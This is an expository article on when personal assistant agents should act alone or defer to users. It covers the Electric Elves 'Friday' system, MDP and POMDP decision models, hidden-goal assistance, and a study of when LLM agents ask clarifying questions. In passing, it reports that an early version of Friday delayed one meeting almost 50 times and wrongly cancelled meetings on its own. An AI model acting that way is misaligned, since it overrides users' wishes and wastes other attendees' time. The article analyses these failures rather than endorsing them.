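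They then ran a disaster simulation in which the agents detected a problem with the human's decision 8.7 seconds before the fires would spread out of control. Over 50 runs per setting, RIAACT saved more buildings than a team that always accepted the human's decision or one that always rejected it. The advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve. The human was simulated, and the researchers set the chance that an objection was useful at 50%. The experiment therefore supports the logic of resolving disagreements when there is time, but it doesn't show how often a real person's assistant would be right to object.

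The same logic applies to the meeting example. Suppose the user's answer is worth only 5 if the GPS reading contradicts it, and 10 once the user and the assistant have resolved the contradiction. Each minute of waiting subtracts 0.5. If a follow-up question takes four minutes, the assistant loses 2 by waiting and gains 5, so it should ask. If the user would take 12 minutes to reply, the assistant would lose 6, more than the 5 it would gain, so it should act on the doubtful answer.

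### When language-model agents should ask

Agents built on large language models also have to decide when to stop and ask as they carry out long tasks, often from incomplete instructions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the value of an answer changes as the work proceeds.

The 84 tasks came from three benchmarks, covering the use of software tools, office work in a simulated company and code repair. Each task was missing one piece of information: the goal (what to produce), an input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule to follow) or the context.

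The agent could not ask for the missing information. The researchers inserted it as a message from the user after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the task normally took. For comparison, they also ran each task in two other ways, one with full instructions from the start and one with the information never supplied. They tested four models, one of them only on the tool-use benchmark, and made three attempts per condition, for a total of more than 6,000 runs.

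On the tool-use benchmark, these were the chances that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| When the information arrived | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An early statement of the goal was worth almost as much as full instructions. By 30% of the way through, three-quarters of the benefit had gone. Gulati and colleagues explain this by commitment, the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If the agent can't undo those actions, the value of an answer at time *t* can be at most

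value at the start × (1 − commitment at time *t*)

An agent quickly becomes committed to a wrong goal because nearly everything it does depends on the goal, whereas only some steps depend on a particular input.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway. The decline in the table is indeed flatter, but the gain over never receiving the information has already fallen to 0.03 by the 30% mark. The results for each type of information come from only 5 to 28 combinations of model and task, so small differences between rows may be noise.

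Their broader claim, that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, fits the results for missing inputs better than the rest of the data. For missing goals, late information made almost no difference. For missing constraints in code repair, the success rate was 0.68 even when the information arrived after 90% of the actions, compared with 0.56 without it.

In a separate test of 100 sessions per model, three of the models could ask a simulated user questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the session and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through, far too late to help much with a missing goal.

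In this study, unlike in a meeting room, the agent got immediate, correct answers without penalty, and nobody was waiting for it to finish. The experiment therefore does not measure response times or wait costs. It measures the equivalent of EQ(e, t), the quality of a decision by the user at time *t*, which Scerri and colleagues allow to vary but hold constant in their worked calculations. Gulati and colleagues show that this quality can fall steeply, even when nobody else is kept waiting.

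The value of asking the user can rise as a meeting approaches. Scerri and colleagues note that users can say more accurately whether they will be on time when the meeting is close, so an assistant may do better to wait before asking if the start is still hours away. The same assistant should ask much sooner about which clients to invite to a meeting it is arranging, because a correct answer that comes after the invitations have gone out can't keep the wrong clients from seeing them.

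## What did the Electric Elves meeting model contain, and how well did it work?

The formulas give the value of a strategy such as eDeA for a user who stays in one place. But Friday's users left their desks, walked to meetings and drove home. Each move changed the chance of a reply, so the right strategy could change within ten minutes. Scerri and colleagues therefore built the elements of their formulas into a Markov decision process (MDP), whose policy specifies an action for each state that might come next. They first built an abstract MDP for any decision that an agent can hand over, then applied it to a single meeting in the delay MDP.

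### The abstract model

A state in the abstract MDP records who controls the decision, whether that person or agent has responded, and the current time step. At each step up to a deadline, the agent can hand over control, take it back, wait, or make a coordination change. The process ends when someone makes the decision or the deadline passes.

| Event | Effect on the clock | Reward |
|---|---|---|
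| The agent hands over control and gets no answer | One step forward | − the wait cost of that step |
| The agent waits and gets no answer | One step forward | − the wait cost of that step |
| The agent makes a coordination change | Back by *v* minutes, at once | − *c* |
| Whoever has control decides | The process ends | + the expected quality of the decision |

The minus signs correct the article's table, which prints both penalties as positive rewards. An agent that maximised those rewards would keep people waiting as long as possible. The fuller reward function later in the article subtracts the penalties.

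Anyone building the model from the article should also check the chance of a reply at each step, which the article gives as the area under the response-time curve for that step. With five-minute steps and a user who takes five minutes on average to reply, that area is 63% for the first step and 23% for the second. But the agent reaches the second step only if the user didn't reply during the first, which happens 37% of the time. The correct chance for the second step is therefore 23% divided by 37%, which is again 63%.

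If the signs and probabilities are right, the policy that earns the most reward is also the best transfer-of-control strategy. The abstract model doesn't define "decision quality" when the agent itself decides, so Scerri and colleagues add three versions of the plan to the state: what the team originally expected, what it expects now, and what the agent predicts will happen. For a meeting, these could be 3:00, 3:15 (after one delay) and 3:30 (when Friday predicts its user will arrive). The gap between the first two measures how far the meeting has already slipped, and the gap between the last two measures how long people will wait if Friday does nothing more.

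### What the delay MDP keeps track of

The delay MDP turns these general features into things that Friday could look up or observe:

| Feature | What it records |
|---|---|
| Time relative to the meeting | Minutes before or after the currently scheduled start |
| Original meeting time | When the meeting was first due to start |
| User location | For example, in the office, at the meeting place or away from the department |
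| Meeting status | What has become of the meeting |
| User response | Whether the user has answered, and with what |

The model has no separate feature for the user's expected arrival time. It uses the user's location instead, since a user who is away from the department shortly before the meeting starts will probably be late or absent. Friday could observe location, though imperfectly, but could only guess at the user's intentions.

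The article does not list the number of past delays as a feature either. The state must still include it, perhaps under meeting status, because the rewards depend on it and the experiments separate states with no delays from states with one or two.

The model has about 2,800 states for each meeting (2,760 in one of the experiments), mostly because it divides time very finely. That is three and a half times as many as in the 800-state example with five-minute steps, but still few enough to solve the model easily.

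Friday's actions are the familiar ones, except that "delay" is several actions, one for each length of delay. Three kinds of change can follow an action. The user may move, for instance from the office to the meeting room, with a probability that depends on their current location. The user may also answer a question from Friday; if they don't, asking has the same effect as waiting. Finally, a delay always shifts the scheduled start by a known amount.

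### The reward, term by term

With every cost subtracted, the reward for one step is

R = (value of the user's answer, if there is one) − λ₁f₁ − λ₂f₂ + λ₃f₃ − λ₄f₄

Each λ is a weight that sets how much its term counts. (The article prints the last term with a plus sign, although it describes f₄ as a cost.)

The value of an answer is the expected quality of the user's decision. This value is high because the model treats any answer as correct.

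The second term is the cost of rescheduling. If *N* is the number of times the meeting has been rescheduled, then

f₁ = g(*N*, meeting) if *N* is less than 4, and infinity otherwise.

The function g depends on the number of attendees, the length of the delay and the time left until the original start. Moving a full lecture at the last minute therefore carries a far larger penalty than moving a chat between two colleagues. The penalty for a fourth delay is infinite, so no benefit can justify one. The rule-based version of Friday put off one meeting almost 50 times, which this reward function would have prevented.

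Next comes the cost of keeping attendees waiting:

f₂ = h(late, meeting) if late is more than 0, and 0 otherwise.

Here "late" is the time between the scheduled start and the user's arrival. This isn't known in advance, so Friday uses the user's location and a model of the user's behaviour to calculate a probability for each possible value.

The term f₃ is the value of the meeting. It has three levels:

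- r(meeting) + r(user) if the user attends
- r(meeting) if the meeting goes ahead without the user
- 0 if it doesn't take place.

A cancellation therefore loses the meeting's whole value, including its value to the other attendees. If the user is a passive listener in a large meeting, r(user) is small and little value is lost when Friday tells the others to start, but if the user is one of two people in a discussion, r(user) is most of the total.

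The last term, f₄, is a penalty for contacting the user, and it applies only when Friday asks something. The penalty is larger for a message to a mobile phone than for a dialog box on the workstation.

Nowhere in this formula is there a number for how good Friday is at deciding. That comes out of the calculation, because each action has several possible outcomes and the reward function puts a value on each of them. Take a meeting worth 4 without the user and 10 with the user, where a 15-minute delay costs 2 and 15 minutes of waiting costs 5. (The numbers are invented, and all the weights are 1.) The user is out of the building. Friday gives a 30% chance of arrival by 3:00, a 60% chance of arrival at 3:15 and a 10% chance of no arrival at all. In that last case, the others wait 15 minutes if they expected the user at 3:00, but start at once if the meeting has moved to 3:15. Then:

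| Action | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Delay by 15 minutes | −2 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 | 7.4 |
| Announce that the user will attend at 3:00 | 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × (10 − 5) + 0.1 × (4 − 5) | 5.9 |
| Announce that the user will not attend | 4 | 4 |

Friday should delay the meeting. If the user is instead down the corridor, with a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of being 15 minutes late, announcing attendance is worth 9.5 and delaying is worth 8, so Friday should announce that the user will attend. Only the user's location has changed, and the rewards are the same in both cases.

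The group used a weight of 2 on rescheduling, a weight of 1 on waiting, and a value of 0.25 for the meeting without the user. Small changes to these values had little effect on the policy. The article lists the factors that go into g but gives no formula for g or h, so other researchers could copy the design but not reproduce Friday's actual policy.

### One path through the policy

If a user with a 3:00 meeting neither arrives nor answers, the assistant following the policy described earlier asks the user at 2:55, waits at 3:00 and delays the meeting by 15 minutes at 3:05. The reward terms explain this order.

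At 2:55 nobody is in the meeting room yet, so the only downside of asking the user a question is the interruption. If the user doesn't answer, the question is still on their screen at 3:00. Asking again would interrupt them a second time without making an answer more likely, so the agent's only sensible options at 3:00 are to wait or to delay the meeting.

Say that a delay costs 3, a meeting with the user is worth 10, and every five minutes there is a 50% chance that the user arrives or answers in time for the meeting to go ahead. The first five minutes of waiting cost 1 and the next five cost 3, because people in a meeting room lose patience. If the user always makes it to a delayed meeting, delaying is worth 10 − 3 = 7 at any point. At 3:00, waiting for five minutes and then delaying if necessary is worth

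−1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 7.5

which is better than 7. At 3:05, waiting another five minutes is worth

−3 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5

so Friday should delay now.

The delay moves the meeting to 3:15. The time feature changes from five minutes after the start to ten minutes before it, the original time stays at 3:00, and the number of delays rises to one. Friday then looks up the action for this new state.

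Scerri and colleagues write this path as ask-then-delay, or eD in the notation above. This string covers only the case where the user neither answers nor arrives. The full policy contains many such strings, and the user's movements determine which one Friday follows.

### Seven months of meetings

Between five and ten Fridays were usually running at any time from June to December 2000. They monitored nearly 700 meetings, spread very unevenly over the ten users, at least one of whom had over 250. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed, including regular meetings cancelled because someone was travelling. Friday usually made at least half of those delays by itself, and users made the rest. These figures count repeated delays of the same meeting once.

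Chalupsky and colleagues, who describe the same system over what seems to be much the same period, give different totals:

| | Scerri and colleagues | Chalupsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings monitored | Nearly 700 | 1,128 |
| Delayed or rescheduled | About half, for most users | 285 (25%) |
| Share of those that the agents handled alone | Usually half or more | 230 (81%) |

Neither article explains the difference. A meeting with three Friday users may have counted once in one tally and three times in the other. "Delayed" and "rescheduled" may also cover different things, since only Scerri and colleagues mention including cancelled meetings. Both sets of figures are too uncertain to quote as exact, but both show that the agents often acted alone and that users often stepped in.

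These counts measure how much Friday did, and a Friday that delayed meetings needlessly would also score well on them. Neither article reports how many of the delays the user wanted, or how often the group's meetings started late before there were agents, so the delays are hard to judge. Chalupsky and colleagues say that group members now sent few emails to warn each other that they would be late, and that people spent less time in meeting rooms waiting for someone. Both benefits are plausible, but they are the group's own impressions, reported without numbers.

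### Did Friday follow the best strategies?

Scerri and colleagues also compared the MDP's behavior with their formulas' recommendations. The comparison covers only cases where the user did not move, as the formulas require. The margin in this table is the difference in expected utility between the best and second-best of the four strategies they calculated (A, e, eA and eDA).

| Meeting | User's location | Best by the formulas | Margin | What the MDP did |
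|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, user active | Office | eDA | 0.15 | DDeDA |
| Small, user active | Away from the department | eA | 3.4 | DDeA |
| Small, user active | Meeting place | eA | 0.1 | eA |
| Large, user passive | Office | eA | 0.09 | DDeA |
| Large, user passive | Away from the department | eA, tied with A | 0 | DDeA |
| Large, user passive | Meeting place | eA | 1.6 | eA |

Scerri and colleagues call the match exact, apart from a slight discrepancy in the first row, provided that one ignores the delays at the beginning of the MDP's strategies. (With those delays removed, the first row as printed matches too.)

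In four of the six cases, the policy was to delay the meeting twice before asking the user anything. In the first case, it delayed the meeting a third time after asking, which used up every delay the reward function allows. Scerri and colleagues explain the early delays as a way to wait until Friday is less uncertain. This makes sense for users who move about, because someone away from the department now may be at a desk in half an hour. The simpler formulas that Scerri and colleagues give leave out these early delays, so they don't account for one of Friday's most noticeable effects on other people's calendars.

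The agreement on the remaining letters is less impressive than it looks, since the recommended strategy is eA in five of the six rows. In the other row, eA is worth only 0.15 less than the best strategy. According to the formulas, an agent that always asked first and then decided alone would have lost almost nothing in any of these cases, as long as it chose the right time limit. That limit varies, and in the fifth row it must be close to zero, because asking first is worth no more than deciding at once. The table therefore supports having a flexible time limit more than it supports having many strategies. The earlier version of Friday already followed eA, but with the limit fixed at five minutes for every decision.

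There is some evidence that Friday used its range of actions in practice. The number of actions it took, not counting waits, varied between meetings, and some meetings involved several. These counts include only the steps Friday reached. If a user answered its first question, the sequence ended early, so Friday's plans may have been longer than these counts.

Even a perfect match would have shown only that the MDP implemented the formulas correctly, because the same researchers chose the inputs for both. If they had overestimated how much people dislike waiting, both would have been wrong in the same direction.

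### Auctions, and three lines of code

The group used a second MDP for its presenter auctions. Each bid had two numbers, one for whether the user was capable of presenting and one for whether they were willing. The agent running the auction had to decide when to stop waiting for bids and pick a winner, or leave the choice to the human team leader.

The main features of the state were the quality of the best bid so far and its lead over the second best. The agent could choose with confidence if everyone had bid and one person stood out, but it had more reason to wait if only a few weak bids had come in. The model did not include a coordination change, because the drawbacks of rescheduling the research meeting would have outweighed any benefit.

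The agent decided five of the seven auctions that Scerri and colleagues list. People decided the other two because of special circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. The agent could close an auction before all nine users had bid, and once did so with four bids. In another auction the winner's bid was "willing but not capable", which may suggest that the group was not eager to present. Chalupsky and colleagues list an eighth auction, in November, which the agent also decided.

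Scerri and colleagues' article gives conflicting years for the auctions. Its list of results puts them in 2001, but another table puts three of them in 2000, on the same days and with the same numbers of bids. The year 2000 is almost certainly right, since Chalupsky and colleagues report these auctions together with the system's use from June to December 2000. Chalupsky and colleagues also list an auction on August 31 where Scerri and colleagues' list of results repeats August 3, so the repeated date is probably also a misprint.

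The auctions let the group test the formulas' prediction that an agent needs different strategies only if conditions change from one decision to the next. Conditions changed constantly for meetings but hardly at all for auctions, because every auction was for the same kind of meeting and the bids arrived in a fairly regular pattern, with slow and fast bidders balancing out. A single strategy should therefore have been enough for auctions. Scerri and colleagues worked out that it was eA, which gives the team leader a chance to choose and then has the agent decide. They replaced the general MDP code with three lines that implemented eA.

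They then ran both versions on the logs of three real auctions and compared how much of the available time was left when each version closed the auction:

| Auction | Bids | MDP | Three-line version |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 20 | 9 | 25% | 26% |
| July 27 | 7 | 14% | 20% |
| August 3 | 8 | 29% | 23% |

The largest gap is six percentage points, or just under six hours in a four-day auction. Scerri and colleagues report that the two versions produced the same result. The timing differed a little because the MDP reacted more to each new bid.

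Three auctions are a small sample, but this is the most careful comparison in the evaluation, because both versions faced the same events and the formulas had predicted the outcome. It also shows that some decisions don't need a model as complex as a Markov decision process. The group did not run the same test for meetings, where the natural comparison would have been a version of eA with an adjustable time limit.

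### Was the new version better than the old one?

Scerri and colleagues say the strongest evidence for the MDP is that none of the four early failures recurred after it replaced the decision trees. They also say that the agents never made a catastrophically bad decision, and that the remaining mistakes were typically minor, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

The model addressed those failures with a large penalty for mistaken cancellations, delays to buy time, and planning ahead. The infinite penalty for a fourth delay made endless delays impossible, so their absence isn't really evidence of how well the MDP modeled its users. The absence of wrongful cancellations is better evidence, since Friday could still cancel meetings.

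How much the later result shows depends on how often the old version went wrong, and there are few records of that. *DON'T CANCEL MY BARCELONA TRIP* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes an early two-week trial of the decision trees with five users, but shows results for only two of them, with 20 data points for one and 10 for the other. The first user's agent stopped making errors after ten meetings, and that user let it act entirely alone. The second user's agent kept making errors, apparently because the user chose something different for each meeting, and it got no freedom to act. The other records are the offline test on 58 meetings and the list of four failures. The list doesn't say how many meetings the failures were drawn from, so there is no failure rate to compare with the later one.

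The later rate is uncertain too. If serious mistakes occur independently across meetings, a run of 700 meetings without one is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as about one in 230. At that rate, an office like this one would average about three serious mistakes in seven months.

The two versions also ran one after the other, and other things changed besides the MDP. Chalupsky and colleagues mention that the system was interrupted for bug fixes and enhancements while it was in use. Users could now forbid certain actions, which may have prevented mistakes that the rewards alone would have allowed. Some users had started arriving a minute or two early, in case their Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Any of these changes could have made the system look more reliable.

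The users of Electric Elves were the group that had built it. They knew what Friday could and couldn't detect, had reasons to put up with its faults, and could repair whatever annoyed them. People in an ordinary office would have had none of these advantages. The designers published their own agents' worst mistakes, so there is no sign that they were hiding failures, but the greater risk is that they overlooked small ones. Developers can easily forgive an unnecessary 15-minute delay in their own system, and a count of catastrophes would not include it.

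Scerri and colleagues call the agents' decisions reasonable but not always optimal, and add that optimality is hard to determine because users' feedback is subjective. Comparing the decision-tree version with the MDP version would have been easier. If Friday's logs of meetings were as complete as its logs of auctions, the group could have run both versions on the same meetings and counted their disagreements. The users could then have said which action they preferred, without knowing which version had chosen it.

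## What if the assistant cannot observe where the user is or what the user wants?

The delay MDP relied on the user's location, which Friday inferred in part from workstation activity. When the keyboard was idle, Friday assumed the user was out, even if the user was at the desk reading papers. Because absent users rarely answer quickly, Friday often acted on its own when the user was there to answer its dialog box.

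Friday chose an action that suited an absent user, but its user was not absent. Better rewards would not have fixed this error. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the assistant avoids such errors by acting on a belief, which gives the probability of each possible state, instead of assuming that it knows the state.

### Reading or away?

A POMDP adds to an ordinary MDP a set of observations and the chance of each observation in each state. After taking action a and observing o, the assistant updates its belief, b, with Bayes' rule:

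new b(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s) / Pr(o)

The sum, taken over every state s the user might have been in, is the chance of s′ before the assistant accounts for the observation. O(o | s′, a) is the chance of seeing o if s′ is the true state. Dividing by Pr(o), the overall chance of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose Friday's estimate at 2:50 is a 60% chance that its user is at the desk and a 40% chance that the user is away. (The numbers about the keyboard and the user's movements are invented.) Over five minutes, a user at the desk has a 10% chance of leaving, and a user who is away has a 10% chance of coming back. At 2:55, before checking the keyboard, Friday calculates the chance that the user is at the desk as 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

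The keyboard has been silent since 2:50. This user reads a lot, and when the user is at the desk, 80% of five-minute periods pass without a keystroke. When the user is away, all of them do. So

new b(at the desk) = 0.8 × 0.58 / (0.8 × 0.58 + 1 × 0.42) ≈ 0.52

The silence has hardly changed the assistant's belief that the user is at the desk. If the user typed almost constantly, with only 10% of periods at the desk silent, the same silence would lower that belief from 58% to 12%.

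In the earlier example of a 3:00 meeting, delaying was worth 5, asking cost 1 and an answer was worth 10. The chance of an answer within five minutes was 63% at the workstation and 8% on the handheld. With those figures, the best action at 2:55 depends on what Friday makes of the silence:

| How Friday treats the silence | Chance that the user is at the desk | Chance of an answer | Value of asking | Best action |
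|---|---|---|---|---|
| As proof of absence | 0% | 8% | 4.4 | Delay |
| As evidence about a constant typist | 12% | 15% | 4.7 | Delay |
| As evidence about a frequent reader | 52% | 37% | 5.8 | Ask |

Asking is better than delaying once the chance that the user is at the desk exceeds about 22%, so Friday should sometimes ask even when the user is probably out.

An unanswered question is also evidence. If the frequent reader doesn't reply within five minutes, the chance that the user is at the desk falls from 52% to about 31%, and the chance of a reply in the next five minutes falls from 37% to 25%. (These figures ignore any further movement or keyboard activity.)

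A hidden location gives the assistant another reason to set a time-out. A time-out never helped when the penalty for waiting was steady and the location was known, but when the location is hidden, the chance of a reply falls the longer the user stays silent. With the earlier figures of 10 for the user's decision, 4 for the assistant's own and a penalty of 0.5 for each minute of waiting, an assistant that starts with a 52% belief should wait about 3.6 minutes, then decide alone.

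A designer could also have fixed Friday's error without a POMDP, by recording "keyboard silent" as a feature of the state and counting how often each user answers then. The frequent reader would answer about 37% of the time, so Friday would ask. A belief is more useful when the assistant must combine several clues from different times, such as a silent keyboard, an unanswered question and an earlier meeting that may have overrun. But its probabilities are harder to estimate from records, because an unanswered question doesn't show where the user was.

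### Why exact planning is expensive

A belief can take any value between 0 and 1, so a POMDP policy can't have a separate entry for each one. Exact solvers compare plans instead. In the example, asking is worth 7.15 if the user is at the desk and 4.4 if the user is away, and its value at any belief in between lies on the straight line joining those two values. Delaying is worth 5 in both cases, so its line is flat. The solver needs to keep only the plans whose lines are highest at some belief.

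Planning is difficult because the number of possible plans grows rapidly with each step. Each plan specifies an action now and a further plan for every observation that might follow. With three actions and two possible observations, there are 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and over 14 million for four. Solvers discard inferior plans before building longer ones, but checking whether a plan is inferior requires solving a linear program, a small optimisation problem. Varakantham (2007) identifies these checks as a computationally intensive phase in *Towards efficient planning for real world partially observable domains*, a doctoral thesis from the Electric Elves group's university.

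Finding the best policy for a POMDP with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems in general.

Many solvers therefore compute approximate answers. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) describes methods that plan for a sample of beliefs and use the resulting plans for other beliefs. Their error is bounded, and they could handle problems with about 1,000 states, compared with the 2,800 in Friday's fully observed model. In *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025), Krale, Koops and colleagues made leading solvers faster by calculating tighter upper limits on the value of a belief.

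### Planning only for beliefs that can occur

A standard exact solver plans for every possible belief, including those that no sequence of events could produce, such as the belief that a user driving to a meeting has moved five miles in five seconds. Varakantham, Maheswaran and Tambe (2005), in *Exploiting Belief Bounds*, reduced the work by planning only for beliefs that a personal assistant could reach.

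In the method described in the thesis, the solver starts with the beliefs the assistant might initially hold and lists the states that can occur at each later step. If a task is at most 25% complete and a user can finish at most another 25% of it per step, it can't be 75% complete at the next step. The solver then calculates the highest probability each state could have after any action and observation. Varakantham derives a way to do this in polynomial time, so the calculation stays manageable as the number of states grows. The solver then discards plans that would be best only for beliefs outside these limits.

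In the keyboard example, the chance that the user is at the desk at 2:55 is between 10% and 90% before Friday checks the keyboard, whatever Friday believed at 2:50. If Friday then detects no typing from the frequent reader, the chance is between 8% and 88%. If it detects typing, the chance is 100%, assuming that nobody else uses the keyboard. A solver can therefore ignore any plan that is best only when the chance is below 8%. A later refinement keeps separate limits for each action and observation, so it can also ignore plans that are best only when the chance is between 88% and 100%.

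The policy for the remaining beliefs is as good as one from a full calculation. But the limits are only as reliable as the transition probabilities. If the designer has ruled out something users occasionally do, such as joining a meeting by phone from the car, the policy won't cover it.

Varakantham and colleagues added their techniques to two of the fastest exact solvers of the time and report order-of-magnitude speed-ups. The thesis includes a harder test of ten problems in which an assistant monitors progress on a shared task, such as writing a paper before a deadline. At each step, the assistant can wait, ask the user about progress or give the task to someone else. Each solver had 20,000 seconds (about five and a half hours) per problem. Neither exact solver finished, even with the limits on beliefs.

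What worked was to combine the limits with an approximation that keeps a new plan only if it beats the others by a margin, ε, at some belief. The total loss is then at most

2 × ε × number of possible observations × number of steps

With a margin of 0.01, five observations and five steps, the policy's value is at most 0.5 below the best possible. The approximation also ran out of time when used alone, but it took less than 100 seconds when combined with the tightest limits on beliefs. On one problem, this was 67 times as fast as combining it with only the list of possible states.

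These tests measured computing time. They show that an assistant could plan with beliefs in some problems of this kind, but not whether it would have made better decisions for office workers than Friday did.

### When the user's aim is hidden

An assistant may know where its user is but not what the user wants. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) models this as a hidden-goal MDP. The user begins each task by choosing a goal, such as a folder to open or a dish to cook, from a fixed list. The assistant knows the list and can observe the situation and everything the user does, but not the goal. The user and the assistant take turns, and the assistant may do nothing on its turn. Both work for the same reward.

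This is a special kind of POMDP in which only the goal is hidden, and the goal stays the same until the task ends. When the user takes action a in state s, the assistant updates the probability of each goal g:

new P(g) = P(g) × π(a | s, g) / Z

Here π(a | s, g) is the chance that a user with goal g would take action a in state s, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a user has opened a calendar entry and is equally likely to want to move the meeting or invite someone else. The user then opens the list of attendees, which 80% of people do when they want to invite someone and 20% do when they want to move the meeting. The probability of "invite" rises from 50% to 80%.

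At first, the assistant has no record of how its user behaves. Fern and colleagues have it assume that the user is close to rational. The probability that a user with a given goal takes an action is then proportional to exp(K × Q), where Q is the action's value for that goal, and a larger K means the user chooses the best action more reliably. The assistant adjusts these probabilities as it observes the user.

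The assistant chooses an action by calculating how good each option would be for each goal, then averaging these values using the goals' current probabilities. This is much faster than solving the full POMDP, but it assumes that all uncertainty about the goal will disappear after one step. Under that assumption, asking the user a question has a drawback and no benefit, so the assistant would never ask one. Fern and colleagues think that looking a few steps ahead would solve this, but their experiments did not include questions, and whether to ask one is among the most important choices a scheduling assistant makes.

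Fern and colleagues also prove that hidden-goal MDPs are PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. General POMDPs with predictable effects are only NP-complete. Hidden-goal MDPs are harder because the user's choices can still be random. In the problem used for the proof, the user's actions reveal nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Real users usually reveal more, since someone who wants to reach a folder tends to move towards it.

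### Help that can do no harm

Fern and colleagues therefore define a more restricted model, the helper-action MDP. For each user action, the assistant has a matching action that makes it easier, such as opening a door before the user reaches it. They assume that the user can do the task competently alone, always accepts help that suits the goal, and loses nothing when the assistant offers the wrong help.

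Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete in general, but a simple rule has a guarantee. Under this rule, the assistant eliminates every goal that doesn't fit the user's behaviour so far. It then offers the help that would suit the largest share of the remaining goals, weighted by their initial probabilities.

Each rejected offer at least halves the total weight of the remaining goals. If the offer suited goals with at least half of the weight, the rejection eliminates all of them. If it suited less than half, the goals that fit what the user did instead also hold less than half, because the assistant had offered the option that suited the most weight.

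The average number of rejected offers per task is therefore at most the entropy of the goal probabilities, which measures uncertainty in bits. For eight equally likely folders, the entropy is 3 bits. If one folder has a 90% chance and the other seven share the rest equally, it is about 0.75.

An assistant that doesn't know the probabilities can treat all the goals as equally likely. The number of rejections in any one task is then at most log₂ of the number of goals, or at most seven for 226 folders. In some problems, no assistant can average fewer than half as many rejections as this limit, so treating the goals as equally likely is close to the best possible approach.

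### Doors, recipes and folders

Fern and colleagues tested their approach on 12 computer science graduate students, who played two games in a single session. In the doorman game, the student crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch something, and each move required an open door. The assistant could open one door per turn. In the kitchen game, the student prepared one of eight recipes while the assistant opened shelves, fetched ingredients, mixed and heated. Two versions of the assistant played each game:

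| Game and version | Actions needed without help | User's actions with help | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorman, simulating the user's next moves | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Doorman, fixed model of the user | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Kitchen, simulating the user's next moves | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |
| Kitchen, without simulation | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |

The first column assumes a perfect player, so the savings for real people may have been larger. In the doorman game, opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. The assistant achieved a little over half of the possible improvement over opening doors at random.

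The more successful version of the kitchen assistant acted early, while the other waited until one recipe was much more likely than the rest. Acting early was fairly safe because the assistant was not allowed to pour ingredients into the bowl, the only step that nobody could undo.

The third test used records of 810 times people had opened or saved files, with a simulated user. The standard Windows method needed an average of 2.6 clicks to reach the right folder. An existing program that recommended three folders reduced this to 1.37, and the new assistant, which considered all 226 folders and revised its recommendations after every click, reduced it to 1.23. Most of the improvement over Windows had therefore already been made by the existing program. The simulated user also accepted every recommendation that shortened the route, which a busy person might not do.

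### From folders to calendars

Some calendar tasks resemble the folder test. If an assistant suggests three times and only the user sees them, a bad suggestion does little harm, and the user's choice helps the assistant improve its next suggestions. The helper-action guarantee should hold approximately if the user looks at the suggestions and the assistant's list of goals includes the correct one.

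The 3 pm meeting is much less like the games, where the user acted on every turn and each action provided evidence about the goal. A user who is late for a meeting may do nothing the assistant can observe for half an hour. The guarantee is based on the number of rejected offers, but a user who doesn't respond has neither accepted nor rejected anything. The user's goal can also change as the meeting approaches, whereas the model keeps it fixed.

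The assumption that wrong help is harmless fails once the assistant contacts other people. Suppose that correctly moving a meeting saves the user one minute, and wrongly moving it wastes two minutes for each of six attendees. The assistant should then move the meeting only if it is more than 92% sure that the user wants it moved. If a folder shortcut does no harm when it is wrong, the assistant should offer it whenever there is any chance that it is right. A designer can include the attendees' lost time in a hidden-goal MDP, but the helper-action guarantee then no longer applies.

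The model also assumes that users behave as if the assistant were not there. Some of Friday's users arrived early because they expected it to delay their meetings, so an assistant that took this as a sign of keenness would have been wrong.

A hidden goal is also a limited form of uncertainty about the reward function, since the assistant knows the rewards for every goal but not which goal applies. It does not cover uncertainty about whether the user will reply. Fern and colleagues contrast their model with COACH, a system that prompted people with dementia as they washed their hands. COACH was given the goal but had to estimate how responsive the person was. They suggest combining the two approaches. This would suit a scheduling assistant well, because whether it should ask the user a question depends on both how unsure it is of the user's wishes and how likely the user is to answer.

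## Why is it hard to write a reward function for a scheduling assistant?

Rewards are harder to get right than probabilities, and much harder to check. Friday's designers had to write down rewards before their agents could plan. An assistant that doesn't know its user's goal can still plan if somebody has written down the rewards for every possible goal.

In the earlier example of a user who is out of the building before a 3:00 meeting, Friday's best action was to delay the meeting by 15 minutes, which was worth 7.4, while announcing that the user would attend at 3:00 was worth only 5.9. A mistake in either the reward function or the probabilities could reverse that order. If the designer set the penalty for a delay at 4 instead of 2, delaying would be worth 5.4. If the designer put the chance of arrival by 3:00 at 70% when it is really 30%, and the chance of arrival at 3:15 at 20%, announcing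 attendance would seem to be worth 7.9. In both cases, Friday would tell everyone to expect the user at 3:00, even though there is a 70% chance that the user will be late and keep them waiting.

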